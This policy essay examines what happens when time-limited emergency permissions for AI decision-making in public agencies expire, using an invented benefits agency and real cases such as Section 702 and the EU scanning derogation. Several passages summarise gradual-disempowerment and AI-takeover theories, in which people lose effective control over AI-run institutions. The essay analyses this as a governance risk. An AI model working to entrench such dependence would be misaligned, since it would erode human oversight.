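# The expiry of emergency AI authority and the dependence that can outlast it

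## What it means for authority to lapse and for a decision to return to people

In a pandemic, a war or a financial collapse, governments often suspend ordinary rules for a fixed time. Legislatures attach an expiry date so that the power ends without anyone having to win a vote. The suspended rules can include those requiring a trained official to judge whether a person qualifies for a benefit or a visa, since a crisis may bring far more cases than officials can read. An *emergency AI authority* is a time-limited legal permission, or a waiver of ordinary safeguards, that lets an agency hand decisions to an AI system during a crisis. The handover may not end when the permission does, because by then the agency may have lost staff, retired its manual procedures, rebuilt its records around the system and signed contracts that run for years.

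Emergencies do create pressure for such a permission. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of US benefits agencies, reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic regular first claims for unemployment benefit ran 11 to 33 times above the level of the preceding three months. Minnesota's agency had 1,500 employees and needed about 4,000 under the federal funding model. Nationally, the share of first payments made within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%. Existing safeguards restrict automated decisions, but their limits are unclear. Federal guidance of January 2021 reserved eligibility decisions for civil servants whom the state had hired on merit, while a 2012 federal handbook acknowledged that some states already let automated systems settle narrow issues on which the facts allow only one conclusion.

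Suppose an agency pays unemployment benefit. In a normal week it receives 10,000 claims, and 200 claims officers decide them, about 50 each. A crisis brings ten times as many. Parliament passes an act that lets the agency, for eighteen months, approve and refuse claims based on an AI system's output, with no officer reading the file. The agency buys the system from a vendor. It works, and people get their money in days. The agency does not replace officers who retire or move to other departments. When the act expires, claims are back to 10,000 a week and 80 officers remain.

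The morning after the authority lapses, a refusal that rests only on the system's output no longer has a legal basis, and the agency's lawyers can point to that. Hardly anything else changes. The usual claims arrive, the servers run, the vendor's next invoice falls due, and the agency still has only 80 officers, down from 200.

### Law and work

*Delegation* here means that an AI system's output settles a decision, whether or not a person signs it. The definition includes signed decisions because a person can easily sign one without making it. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* recounts a US court case over grants that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had ended with the help of ChatGPT. The government maintained that the chatbot had only supplied "context". The court found that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's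 classifications and reasons to justify ending one grant after another. It also held DOGE responsible for them because DOGE had chosen the tool and written the prompt. So a decision can be delegated even when a person signs it, and delegating it does not shift the responsibility.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply a theory from political science that treats the agency as a principal and the AI system as its agent, as a client is the principal of a lawyer. One of the tensions they derive is dependency. As a government cuts its human capacity, the delegation becomes harder to revoke because the skill has gone and the money is spent. This argument is theoretical. Their experiment measured how people in the United Kingdom felt about descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions, so it does not show whether an agency could take the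 work back.

People can delegate decisions without losing control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper about far more extreme outcomes, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The question for the invented agency is how much of this remains in month eighteen.

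A legal authority *lapses* when it expires without a new decision to end it. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 14-21, Change 1* (2021), the temporary American pandemic benefit programmes would expire on 6 September 2021, but a state could leave earlier by giving thirty days' written notice. States that gave notice decided to stop, so the authority lapsed only in those that did nothing.

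The work continued after that day. States had to take new applications for one of the programmes for another thirty days, and they had to keep deciding claims for the earlier weeks, including appeals, until they had resolved every issue. The agreement between state and federal government stayed in force for those weeks. This worked much like a *savings clause*, a provision that keeps specified acts, orders or proceedings valid after the law behind them has ended. A legislature can also grant a *wind-down period*, the time between the end of permission and the date by which use must stop. The act in the invented case contains neither, so it has no rule for a claim that came in at ten to midnight.

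*Reversion* is the return of a decision to people who can make it without the AI system and who actually do so. It has not happened if the decision is assigned to 80 trained officers who never open a file, or to 200 willing recruits who don't know the rules.

Lapse is therefore the end of a legal permission, while reversion means that people take the work back, and either can happen without the other. On the morning after expiry, the system's authority at the invented agency has lapsed, but officers have not taken back the decisions. Reversion could also have come first. If managers had noticed in month four that the system was wrongly refusing seasonal workers, they could have switched it off and put officers back on the files with fourteen months of permission still to run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents that transact with one another, makes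 the same distinction. Under the proposal, revocation ends an agent's authority and determines the legal position of whatever it does afterwards, but stopping the agent is a technical job that may require action on each of its sub-agents. The proposed remedy is a credential that expires, so that other parties' systems refuse the agent's transactions even if it is still running. The invented agency has no such device, so its payment software accepts the system's output on the day after expiry just as it did the day before.

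### Five ways the morning after can go

Parliament presumably intended *full reversion* when it set the expiry date: the system is off, and officers read the files and decide. On the figures above, 80 officers can decide 4,000 claims a week, which leaves 6,000 undecided. Official training for this kind of work typically takes six to eight weeks, as Ho and colleagues report. If 120 recruits start on the first morning and train for eight weeks, 48,000 claims are waiting when they finish, even if no experienced officer stops deciding claims to teach them. After California's agency hired extra staff early in the pandemic, certain tasks took two to five times longer. Once the recruits are trained, the 200 officers can only keep pace with new claims, so the backlog stays until the agency pays for overtime or more people. Full reversion is possible here, but to avoid a backlog the agency has to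 begin preparing months before the expiry date.

Putting an officer's signature on each decision is much easier. In *nominal reversion*, people formally decide again but in practice adopt the AI system's output. Eighty officers would each have to get through 125 claims in a 37.5-hour week, which allows 18 minutes per claim, where they once had 45, and the system's recommendation is already on the screen. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a work on the principles of digital government, requires for the gravest decisions a human being who is present in the act of deciding, accountable for it and traceable to it. A signature makes the officer traceable, and perhaps accountable. Presence is harder to establish, because an officer who agrees with the system 98 times in 100 may be rubber-stamping or may simply be looking at correct recommendations, and no single file will show which.

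The agency might also end the vendor's contract, announce that it has done so, and buy a different system. This is *vendor substitution*, in which one supplier's AI system replaces another's and the delegation continues. Claimants would notice little or no change. The legal position also stays the same, because the new system needs a legal basis just as much as the old one did.

Parliament can supply that basis through *re-authorisation*, which gives a delegation a new legal footing by renewing the emergency authority or through ordinary law. At the invented agency, Parliament might extend the same act for one more year, or permanently amend the benefits statute after hearings and a proper debate. Either is proper, though they are very different acts of government.

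Agencies that rely on a temporary permission are likely to ask for its renewal, as happened with an American waiver. In 2020 Congress relaxed the merit-staffing rules so that states could take on temporary staff, rehire retirees and, in the statute's words as quoted by the U.S. Department of Labor, take "other temporary actions to quickly process applications and claims". The waiver was due to expire on 31 December 2020, but by the time of the Department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2*, the date had moved to 14 March 2021. The state workforce agencies' association then asked Congress, in NASWA's *2021 Legislative Priorities* (2021), for an extension through 2022 because states had relied on the flexibility and claims were still high. The request does not prove dependence, since continued high claims are a good reason to extend such a waiver, and this one concerned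 temporary staff rather than software.

The remaining possibility is *continued use without authority*. The agency leaves the system on, perhaps while its lawyers look for a theory, and anyone who finds out can challenge any of its refusals. Something similar happened in the European Union in 2026, with companies instead of an agency. Since 2021, a temporary exception to EU privacy law had let message providers scan private communications for child sexual abuse material, which some of them use AI to do. The exception expired on 3 April 2026. Social Media Today's *Major social platforms issue joint warning about child safety in EU* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would go on taking voluntary action. European commissioners had warned in March that such scanning would be unlawful after the expiry. *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle*, an article on the German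 site netzpolitik.org, reports that the Commission declined to answer when journalists asked whether the companies were now breaking the rules, and that the companies left open how they would proceed.

The gap closed in July. More members of the European Parliament voted against revival (314) than for it (276), but blocking it required 361 votes (Sims, 2026, *The EU just revived a law that lets Meta and Google scan*). The revived exception runs until April 2028 (Telecompaper, *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*). The lapse, a declared intention to carry on and the re-authorisation all happened in less than four months.

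### What can hold a delegation in place

After the lapse, four things at the agency still stand in the way of full reversion. The first is a shortage of *staff*, because the officers who could decide a claim have left. To replace them, the agency needs posts, recruits, trainers and time. Learning the job takes longer than the official weeks of training suggest. Ho and colleagues cite an employee of California's agency who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

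*Manual procedures* are the forms, checklists and habits an officer relies on to know what to check and in what order. They matter because there are so many rules (Ho and colleagues mention 3,600 requirements for judging eligibility for unemployment benefit). The agency would have to write the procedures down again, update them for every change in the law since the crisis began, and rehearse them on real claims.

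*Data systems* change when software becomes their main user. The invented agency's files may now consist of scores and coded fields, with the employer's letter and the claimant's explanation somewhere in an archive. Officers need screens that show the original evidence, and links to tax and wage records that work when the AI system is off.

*Contracts* bind the agency to pay and may leave the vendor holding the data or the configuration. EPIC (2023), a US privacy organisation, observes that agencies buy AI systems through the same process as elevators and printers, although AI systems displace the agency's own decision-making. To end a contract, an agency needs a right to terminate at expiry, a duty on the vendor to help with the handover, and a budget for both.

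The *exit cost* is the one-off cost of reversion, which covers hiring, training, rebuilding systems, ending contracts and clearing the backlog. An agency is in *operational lock-in* when it would not adopt the system today but keeps it because the exit cost is too high. An agency that keeps the system because it would choose it again is not locked in, even if the two cases look similar from outside.

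### What kind of evidence exists

No fully documented case has come to light in which a government handed decisions to an AI system under an emergency authority, the authority expired, and someone tracked what happened to the work. The closest match is a law passed in 2020 by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament. It permitted regulations that could let the national benefits agency make decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The regulations could remain in effect only as long as the outbreak, or the danger of one, lasted. According to a Stortinget committee report, there was no time for ordinary public consultation on the bill. Section 5 of a draft regulation from Regjeringen, the Norwegian government, contains the power.

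On paper, that closely resembles the invented agency. But automated processing includes plain rule-following software, and Advokatforeningen's *Årstalen 2025* (2025), the annual address of the Norwegian Bar Association, describes public-sector automation in Norway as having made little use of AI so far. No known account follows the automated decisions past the end of the outbreak. The Norwegian case can show that a legislature will write such a permission quickly, but not what happens after the permission ends.

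Each of the other cases covers a different part of the problem. In the American pandemic programmes, work continued past an expiry date, but people were doing that work. Companies declared that they would carry on after the European scanning exception lapsed, but that case involves no decision that officials used to make. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can show what a stop demands of an agency that depends on a system, though the stop came by order and not by expiry. The dealings of England's National Health Service (NHS) with the data company Palantir bear on how software outlasts a crisis, though that software organises records more than it decides cases. Section 702, an American surveillance power, had been expired for over two months by 20 August 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). It can help test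 whether legal permission ends on its expiry date, but it is an authority to collect communications, not to let an AI system decide.

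## Three views of what happens after expiry

Writers on emergencies and on technology give grounds for three forecasts of what the invented agency does in month nineteen. In the first, it stops delegating work to the AI system because its permission to do so has expired. In the second, it keeps using the system because it can no longer do the work without it. In the third, it keeps the system because the system turned out to be better than what it replaced, which nobody would have discovered without the crisis. Most of these writers had terrorism, pandemic rules or the size of government in mind, and their arguments don't always apply to an AI system.

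### Expiry ends the delegation

An expiry date means that supporters of a power have to win a vote to keep it, where otherwise its opponents would have to win a vote to end it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) works this idea out in detail in an essay on terrorism after 11 September 2001, and above all on the detention of suspects. Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, warns that emergency measures tend to long outlast the need for them, but he thinks a constitution can contain a rule that makes them stop.

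Under Ackerman's rule, the executive may act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority can then sustain the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months requires 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". If the emergency ends, the threshold for declaring a new one falls only as gradually as it rose, so a government cannot let the power lapse and quickly restart it with a bare majority. The invented Parliament granted eighteen months in a single vote. On Ackerman's schedule, the same period would require nine votes, six of them at 80%.

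He starts from the default, which is that the power ends if legislators disagree, lose interest or adjourn. Under the German constitution, by contrast, a declared state of defence continues until both houses vote to end it. The European scanning exception was revived even though more members voted against it than for it, which shows how much such rules matter.

Each vote also gives opponents a date to work towards. Ackerman expects legislators who dislike the power to support it while the public is frightened, then oppose it later by saying that they have backed the president twice and enough is enough. He would give opposition parties a majority of the seats on the oversight committees, and give those committees immediate access to all documents, so that legislators know what they are voting on. At a benefits agency, the documents would include records of error rates and staff numbers.

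The prospect of those votes gives an executive that will need the opposition in two months reason to use its powers sparingly. At the invented agency, this is the part of the scheme that could help with the staffing problem. A manager would be rash to let experienced officers go if permission might end in eight weeks, but could put off the question if permission were guaranteed for eighteen months.

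Legal liability adds pressure to stop using the AI system after the act expires, though Ackerman doesn't make this argument himself. He reports a suggestion by two law professors, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, that in an extreme crisis officials should break the law openly and then face liability unless their fellow citizens ratify what they did. He rejects it because officials who make a virtue of lawlessness may not stop. His objection doesn't apply to the milder argument that an official who keeps relying on the system after expiry can no longer cite the act in defence. Agencies will worry more about this if claimants are likely to find out and sue.

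Ackerman defends expiry but does not favour an absolute end date. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which it ends whatever the conditions. He thinks that ending an emergency in law while it continues in fact invites lawlessness. The invented agency is in a similar position, with 6,000 claims a week that nobody can decide, so he would expect trouble there too.

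The historical record is mixed. Roman dictators held office for six months without renewal, and Ackerman reports that none of about ninety, over three centuries, broke the rule. But when a dictator stepped down, the consuls and the Senate were still there to govern. The American National Emergencies Act of 1976 has achieved much less. A declaration under the Act ends after a year, but the president can renew it just by notifying Congress. Zhong, Makridis and Diddams (2020), in *Emergency Executive Powers*, count 64 declarations, 35 of them still in effect in April 2020. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in 1981. Presidents have also put old declarations to new uses. In 2017 President Trump relied on the one from September 2001 to let the Air Force, which was short of pilots, recall up to 1,000 retired ones. Congress can vote to end a declaration, but it needs a supermajority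 to override a veto, whereas Ackerman's escalator would require supermajorities to extend emergency powers.

This record shows that an expiry date alone is not enough, which is consistent with Ackerman's view that the Act needs radical revision. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* proposes that a declaration last only until 60 days into the next session of Congress, so that legislators have to ratify or change what the president has done. It adds that if Congress has been content with an "emergency" for more than forty years, the power may really be an ordinary delegation mislabeled as an emergency power.

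Further support comes from scholars with little sympathy for Ackerman's scheme. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, defend courts that defer to the executive in emergencies, and Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, later criticized Ackerman by name. The 2003 article rejects the idea of a *ratchet*, in which each emergency enlarges executive power and the power never fully recedes. Posner and Vermeule object that the theory's supporters haven't identified a mechanism that would let powers rise but keep them from falling. They also find its assumptions about the rationality of people who consent to such changes implausible. In their view, technological and demographic change explains the long growth of executive power better than a string of emergencies does, and the rise of individual rights is a trend in the other direction. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives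 usually gain authority in emergencies, but questions whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

If there is no general ratchet, there is less reason to expect a delegation to survive its legal basis. But Posner and Vermeule write about constitutional powers, which a court or a legislature can take back by a ruling or a vote, and a vote cannot bring back 120 trained officers. It is fair of Posner and Vermeule to demand a mechanism, and people who expect dependence to last can provide one without a theory of constitutional law.

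### Dependence outlasts the authority

Robert Higgs gave the ratchet its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how American government grew. He argued that government expands in wars and depressions and only partly contracts afterwards. A crisis leaves behind new agencies, court rulings that approved the emergency measures, and a public that has got used to them. Zhong and colleagues cite the book to support the claim that lingering powers burden the economy and undermine liberty. In Higgs's history, a crisis typically leaves a larger government. Delegating to AI could instead leave an agency with fewer officials than it had before, and the ratchet would then hold because the people who could run the old arrangement had gone.

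*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them, for instance as workers and taxpayers, and that this need weakens as AI systems take over the work. People can then lose influence without anyone seizing power. For example, an agency that needs 200 claims officers has to listen when they complain that a new rule refuses people it shouldn't. If the agency comes to need only a vendor and a server, it may never hear that complaint, because no one is left whose job would lead them to make it.

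*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a short theoretical paper that builds on this idea, gives emergencies a distinct role. Its scenario is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Visible crises draw money and skilled analysts away from slower work. Human deliberation looks expensive compared with using AI, so institutions bypass it, and each time they do, their people become less able to exercise judgement. Once that ability falls below a certain threshold, recovery remains possible in theory but is too expensive to compete for funds. People keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer use them to contest the AI's decisions.

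In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls to that threshold within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems extend this only to between 25 and 35 years. The figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any agency, so they are weak evidence. They also describe a whole society, and a single office can lose its skilled people far sooner, so they offer little reassurance about a delegation that lasts eighteen months.

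Wuttke and colleagues focus more on agencies as they are now. A principal wants a capable agent, but if the agent's expertise far exceeds the principal's, the principal can no longer supervise or overrule it. Standard principal-agent theory also assumes that the principal dictates the contract, but a government that buys AI from outside often has to accept a vendor's standard product and terms. It therefore begins in a weak position, then loses the staff whose knowledge would help it renegotiate. Wuttke and colleagues call the likely result "failure by success" because the early gains are real and encourage wider use while obscuring the loss of control.

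Their survey gives some idea of how voters might react along the way. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short texts, on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, each randomly chosen from five versions. The baseline version described people doing the work, and another described an AI system doing it and the benefits that would bring. The other three repeated the benefits and each added one risk: that the state comes to depend on AI and loses its human capacity, that people may be unable to contest the decisions, or that nobody can see how the system reaches them. After each text, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, and said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same amount.

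Describing only the benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. When the text included the paragraph on dependency as well, the sense of lost control averaged 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 in the baseline, and trust fell below the baseline. The share of people who felt a lack of control rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. (The paper also gives 45.4% for a different question, so one of the two figures may be an error, but this would not affect the averages.) The other two risks had nearly the same effect, and 65.6% to 70.5% of respondents wanted less AI in the three versions that described a risk. An earlier test with 301 people checked that readers understood the point about dependency. The text raised their agreement that the government could no longer function effectively without AI by 1.57 points.

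These are reactions to a description of dependency, but they suggest a timing problem for anyone who relies on an expiry date. Claimants whose money arrives in days see the system's benefits, but they don't see the staff numbers or the retired manuals. Voters may well be content with the system on the day the authority lapses, and angry a year later when they learn that the agency cannot go back to its old way of working. The legislators Ackerman counts on would then get their vote before the public had given them a reason to use it.

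### What remains is better

Some changes made in a crisis may be worth keeping. Early in the pandemic, as governments were rapidly suspending rules, McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer (2020) argued this in *A Fresh Start* for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. They called the crisis a "stress test" for American institutions, and took many of the suspensions as an admission that some rules meant to serve the public fail to do so. Airport security, which had limited liquids to 3.4 ounces for 14 years, waived the limit for hand sanitiser. When the pandemic hit, 28 states required healthcare providers to get official permission before adding acute hospital beds. By the end of March, 15 states had suspended or modified their laws of this type. None of the examples involves AI.

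McLaughlin and colleagues would also reverse the default, so that a suspended rule stayed suspended until someone plausibly showed that restoring it served a legitimate public purpose. A commission of 12 to 24 independent academic experts, with no officials or companies that had a direct interest in the rules, would study them for three to six months. Its recommendations would take effect as a single package unless Congress passed, and the president signed, a resolution rejecting it. They model this on the commission that has closed 350 obsolete military bases since 1988, after local interests had protected such bases for decades.

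Ackerman would let emergency measures expire unless a growing majority renews them, while McLaughlin and colleagues at Mercatus would keep suspended rules from returning unless someone justifies them. They disagree partly about facts. Ackerman fears that emergency measures will persist, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues came to fear that the old rules would return. In April 2020 they expected "considerable momentum" for a review of those rules, but by February 2022 a new version of *A Fresh Start* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer 2022) warned of a temptation to return to business as usual. If they were right to worry, old rules can return easily, which counts against a general ratchet towards permanent emergency measures.

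McLaughlin and colleagues say that old rules last because organised groups profit from them and agency employees defend the ones they have spent years learning. If so, experienced staff help pull an agency back to its former procedures. But that pull may be weaker once an agency relies on AI, as at the invented agency, where 120 of those 200 people are gone.

In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), Posner and Vermeule, who doubt the ratchet, make a broader case for keeping what a crisis has changed. They agree with Tushnet that emergencies produce information. Airline security before 11 September 2001 rested on the assumptions that hijackers were unwilling to die and unable to fly the plane, and the attacks showed that both were wrong. They add that emergencies let leaders pass reforms that an entrenched status quo had blocked, such as the emancipation of the slaves in the Civil War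 and social security in the Great Depression. Emancipation outlasted its crisis and is not a case of lock-in, so we can infer very little about why a measure lasted from the fact that it did.

American telehealth rules are a smaller example of the difficulty. As of 2015, 36 states and the District of Columbia required a provider to meet a patient face to face before writing any prescription, and Arizona's governor suspended that rule in 2020. The federal health department announced that doctors in its programmes could be paid for telemedicine in states where they held no licence. Congress has since extended pandemic telehealth rules repeatedly. Perhaps people learned during the crisis that telehealth was a better way to deliver care. But a clinic that had given up office space would also want an extension, whether or not its patients were better off, and Ackerman would want Congress to have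 to keep acting, as it did. We can't tell from the extensions alone which explanation is right. Telehealth is also a mild test of dependence, since a doctor who sees patients by video can still examine one in person.

Other advocates of deregulation see limits to the argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, advised a congressional office against making every pandemic suspension permanent. It noted that some decisions that are wise in a crisis are foolish in ordinary times, and that policymakers who expect a suspension to become permanent may hesitate to grant the next one. The first point applies to the invented agency, whose AI system proved useful when claims were ten times their normal number and most people would otherwise have faced a long wait. At the normal volume of 10,000 claims a week, the system should be compared with an officer who has 45 minutes for each file,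 and the crisis provided no evidence for that comparison.

Most of the Mercatus examples also differ from an AI delegation because they free somebody to act, such as a nurse, a hospital or a traveller. A waiver that lets an agency refuse claims by machine removes a protection from the claimant, so a presumption in favour of keeping the waiver needs a separate argument. *How to Create a Fresh Start Initiative in Your State* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer, 2020) is more cautious, arguing that if it was prudent to abandon a rule in the crisis, it is equally prudent to assess whether to repeal or reform it for good. Such an assessment could also lead to restoring the old safeguard.

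Zhong and colleagues, who also wrote for Mercatus, would separate a useful change from the emergency power that introduced it. They want an emergency declaration to expire after about six months unless Congress extends it, with a total limit of a few years, and they want the legislature to approve any permanent change. This view is the easiest to apply to AI. The emergency authority would lapse, and anyone who wanted to keep an AI system would need the legislature to authorize it under ordinary law. But if an agency could not pay benefits without the system, legislators would have little choice but to authorize it.

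### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and real cases bear on all of them.

1. Does the permission end on the expiry date? Ackerman's argument needs a clean end. Savings clauses, wind-down periods and cheap renewals can all blur it, and a delegation may then continue quite lawfully.

2. Can people take the work back? If an agency can rehire and retrain within a few months, the argument from dependence loses most of its force. If the skill took years to build, a date in a statute does little to restore it.

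3. Can the agency undo its data systems and contracts? Trained officers are of limited use if the files contain only scores, or if the vendor holds the records.

4. Do agencies obey an order to stop? Ackerman's scheme assumes that use ceases when the vote fails. An agency that cannot function without the system might ask for exemptions, delay, or comply only on paper.

5. If the system stays, does that show lock-in or preference? Economists have models of path dependence and exit cost that can help to tell them apart. Without some such test, McLaughlin and colleagues could count the system's survival as a success, and Wuttke and colleagues could count it as a loss of control.

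## Whether legal permission really ends on the expiry date

After the act expires, the invented agency's lawyers have to work out whether the permission has really ended. It can continue in four ways. Parliament or a minister may renew it. A savings clause may cover cases that are still open. An order signed the week before the act expired may remain in force for another year. Or an older law, passed for other reasons, may already allow much the same use of the system.

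The older law gets the least attention and probably matters most for AI. It may already allow the use of a system, and an emergency waiver may only suspend the safeguards around it, such as telling claimants about the system, assessing its effects beforehand, or having a person review each result. When such a waiver expires, the safeguards return and the system stays in use.

### Renewal and unfinished cases

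Renewal is easiest where one person can do it. The American National Emergencies Act lets the president renew an emergency by publishing a notice in the ninety days before its anniversary and sending it to Congress, without showing that the danger persists. Presidents have renewed the Iranian emergency more than forty times. They have also declared new emergencies since Zhong and colleagues' count, including two on 20 January 2025, on energy and the southern border. The Act also requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but they have mostly ignored this duty.

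A renewal that requires only one signature is weak evidence of dependence. A president may sign because sanctions depend on the emergency declaration, or because nobody in the White House sees a reason not to.

When an emergency ends, section 1622 of title 50 of the US Code stops officials from using the powers that came with it, with three exceptions. Officials can finish any action or proceeding still open on the date the emergency ended. They can bring proceedings over things people did before that date. Rights, duties and penalties that had already arisen by then stay in force.

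Without such a rule, a claimant the invented agency paid in month seventeen might wonder whether the payment was still valid. But the rule suits unemployment benefit badly, because claimants typically have to confirm every week or two that they are still out of work, so one claim can stay open for months. If the invented Parliament had copied the American clause, the agency could argue that every open claim was an unfinished proceeding and that its AI system could keep deciding each one until it closed. The American wording doesn't settle this, though a court might well answer that the clause preserves the claim but not the method of deciding it.

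Temporary powers do sometimes end. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary provisions two years, and most of those still in force expired at the end of 24 March 2022. The House of Commons had to vote every six months on keeping them. Ministers could extend a provision by up to six months, and they did so for a handful, on matters such as inquests, courts and sick pay. Parliament then gave remote court hearings a permanent basis in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, and the remaining temporary provisions ended. It probably helped that the Act had mostly changed what officials could do and hadn't replaced them with software, so they were still there to do the work when it ended.

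### Orders that run on

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a surveillance law, not an emergency AI authority, but it shows how an order can outlive the statute behind it. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and requires companies to hand them over. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report. Congress let the law lapse at the end of 12 June 2026.

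Collection continued the next day, lawfully on the usual reading. The court that oversees the programme approves its categories and procedures for a year at a time, rather than individual targets, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out, even if the statute expires first. The current approval dates from March 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Intercept, gives 17 March 2027 as the day the existing orders end. Collection can therefore continue for nine months after the statute expired. If the court had signed on 11 June, collection could have continued for almost a year.

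Lawyers and legislators disagree about how secure this is. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge the orders and stop supplying material for an unknown time. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could remove. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants stronger privacy protections, thinks the law is clear. Companies that refuse risk a fine of $250,000 a day, and the court has thirty days to resolve a challenge to a statute it has already reviewed. Advocates on all sides expected challenges to fail. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the collection of foreign communications. He still wanted a renewal soon,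 in case companies stopped complying.

Congress had not renewed the law by late November. On 29 April the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew it until April 2029, in a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. A short extension failed in the House on 11 June, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports. Democrats who usually back the programme had turned against renewal because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting intelligence director. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, later concluded that a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that it could pass that year at all.

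More than two dozen groups have asked party leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They want an open debate on requiring a warrant before officials search the collected material for Americans' messages. They argue that AI makes this more urgent because it lets the government analyse such data cheaply. An opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, says the court criticised agencies for running such searches through filtering tools without logging them.

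The orders still in force seem to have eased the pressure of the expiry date. On Ackerman's account, an expiry date works because supporters of a power lose it unless they find the votes to renew it. Here they kept the power without the votes, so the deadline that matters is in March. Reformers benefit too, because they can hold out for a warrant requirement without being blamed for cutting off intelligence.

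An AI authority could continue past its expiry date in the same way. Suppose the invented act had let a minister approve whole categories of claims for automated decision, for a year at a time. An approval signed in month seventeen would let the system keep deciding those claims until month twenty-nine, unless the act ended all approvals when it expired.

### When another law already allows the use

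Ministers made most of England's lockdown rules under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date, rather than under the Coronavirus Act. When the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers ended in March 2022, ministers could still have ordered pubs to close.

Ordinary benefits law might let the invented agency use software to help officers decide claims, provided that it tells claimants, assesses the software's effects before using it, and has an officer review every case. Suppose the emergency act waived these three conditions. When the act expires, the agency has to start meeting them, but it doesn't have to switch the software off or get new permission. No vote takes place, so the opponents Ackerman counts on have no chance to block the software's continued use. To prevent this, a drafter would have to make the act end the use of the software as well as the waiver.

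The safeguards are also likely to return in a weaker form. An impact assessment done before adoption can stop a project on which the agency has spent little, but eighteen months later the assessors are examining the system that pays everybody's benefits, and a bad result is much harder to act on. The notices are easy to send and will probably go out on time, but 80 officers must do the review, with 18 minutes for each claim. The likely outcome is nominal reversion, this time with proper legal backing.

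How far an agency can do this depends on where ordinary law draws the line between helping with a decision and making it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, though a law can authorise them if it contains safeguards. The Norwegian permission of 2020 covered such decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, an agency that loses its permission may not be able to comply just by adding an officer who nearly always follows the system's recommendation.

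In American benefits law, a 2012 federal handbook tolerated automated decisions on narrow, clear-cut issues. A state agency could therefore keep using its system for those issues after an emergency and argue, one issue at a time, that more of its work is just as narrow and clear-cut.

All of this assumes that another law exists. The French government tried out an AI system for which there was none.

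### Algorithmic cameras in France

A French law of 19 May 2023 allowed AI software to analyse images from surveillance cameras at the Paris Olympics and at other sporting, recreational and cultural events exposed to serious risks. The law forbids facial recognition. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale*, the software looks for situations that officials have defined in advance, such as an intrusion, an abandoned object or a crowd movement, and alerts a human operator, who alone decides what to do. This is weaker than delegation because the software only directs the operator's attention.

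The trial ended on 31 March 2025, and the legal permission did lapse. Parliament had tried to extend it through a transport security bill, but on 24 April the Constitutional Council found that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalls in a submission to the Council. The government tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. That bill was still before the National Assembly on 9 December, more than eight months after the trial ended, when Riotton (2025) reported on its security provisions in *Document faisant état de l’avancement des travaux*.

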